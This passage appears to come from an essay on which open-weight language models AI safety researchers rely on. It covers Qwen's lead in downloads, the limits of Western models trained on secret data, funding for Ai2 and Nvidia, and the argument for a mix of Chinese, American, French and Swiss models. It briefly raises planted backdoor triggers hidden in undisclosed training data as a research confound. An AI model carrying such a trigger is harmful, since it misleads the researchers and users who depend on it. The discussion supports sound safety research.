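Qwen still has a large lead over the newer Western families in Dunivin's figures for science as a whole. Downloads of Nvidia's and Ai2's models are growing, but from a low base. Lambert and Brand counted 30.7 million downloads for Nvidia and 14.8 million for Ai2 between August 2025 and late March 2026. In February alone, Qwen had more than three times that combined total.

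The available evidence therefore suggests that safety researchers are keeping Qwen and adding Western models when an experiment requires one. Answering the question properly would require classifying the models used in several hundred safety papers from each year, as Dunivin did for science in general.

### What a Western model would not fix

Using a Western model trained on secret data removes only some of the confounds. Chinese developers haven't trained it to follow the Party's positions, and American contractors may be allowed to use it. But nobody outside OpenAI, Google or Amazon can search those companies' training data for a benchmark question or a planted trigger. In 2025 Willison described secret training data as the root of the worry about backdoors in Chinese models, and the argument applies equally to Western models trained on secret data.

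Western models can also depend on Chinese ones. K2-Horizon learned largely from the outputs of two Chinese models, and even OLMo 3 learned from Qwen. For OLMo 3's preference training, Ettinger and colleagues used answers by Qwen3 32B as the better examples and answers by the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B as the worse ones. Because they documented this, a researcher who finds the same habit in Qwen and OLMo 3 can test the OLMo 3 checkpoint from before that stage. If the recipe were closed, the researcher might never learn that the two models were connected.

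Western companies can also stop publishing weights, as Meta did for more than a year. In *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026), Lambert argues that the future of open models depends more on economics than on ability. He thinks Nvidia and Amazon, which both make chips, want good models to become cheap and widely available. That gives them a reason to keep releasing models for as long as free ones help sell their chips or cloud services. He also considers it crucial whether revenue-sharing licences bring in enough money, because this could decide whether the latest releases are a lasting change.

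Even a company that keeps publishing its flagship models may not meet researchers' needs. Amazon's customers want a model they can run and adapt, and few of them will ask for checkpoints from the middle of pretraining. NVIDIA's models are among the best documented from any large company, but they aren't made mainly for safety research. NVIDIA presented its December releases as a way to advance American technology leadership in business, robotics and healthcare.

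Public and charitable funding suits research better but may be less secure. In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia announced a joint grant to Ai2 to develop fully open models for science. Less than a year later, the White House's senior science adviser said that total federal research funding would fall in 2027, even as the government pledged $5 billion for AI in the research it supports (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). A general cut would make new grants harder to win, though it wouldn't necessarily affect existing ones.

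Ai2's chief executive, Ali Farhadi, also stepped down in 2026. In November Google gave the institute about $5 million in cash and $1.8 million in cloud credits, but the gift was for a tool that projects climate change (Bishop, 2026, *Ai2 gets $5M from Google*). The cash alone is almost twice what Ettinger and colleagues estimated for the computing behind the larger OLMo 3 model, so fairly small donations could keep such work going if donors chose to support it. Nvidia also promised American science $1 billion over five years (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia commits $1 billion to US science over five years*), but relying on that money would make open research depend on how well one chip company does.

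### The case for models from several countries

If every safety group moved from Qwen to Gemma, their results would still share confounds, only different ones. Using both would help more, as would adding a European model. A group can already assemble a good set of models with about eight billion weights each: Qwen3-8B from China, OLMo 3 7B from the United States, Ministral 3 8B from France and Apertus 8B from Switzerland. All four have base models and Apache 2.0 licences, and each fits on one processor with room for adapter training. If the models gave different results, the group could check the training data for OLMo and Apertus.

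Using a mix of four model families also protects a research programme against political decisions. If Congress barred Chinese models from federally funded work, the project's American members could continue with the other three families. If Google, Nvidia or Ai2 stopped publishing models, the group would still have recent ones from other developers. Developers also handle refusals differently, so if an attack works on only one of the four models, researchers can more easily recognise it as a weakness of that model.

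Models from the four countries aren't independent samples, because their training data includes some of the same web pages and OLMo draws on Qwen. Using a mix of them is most useful for politically sensitive subjects, where the developers' rules differ most. A researcher could compare Chinese, American and Swiss models to find omissions in all of them.
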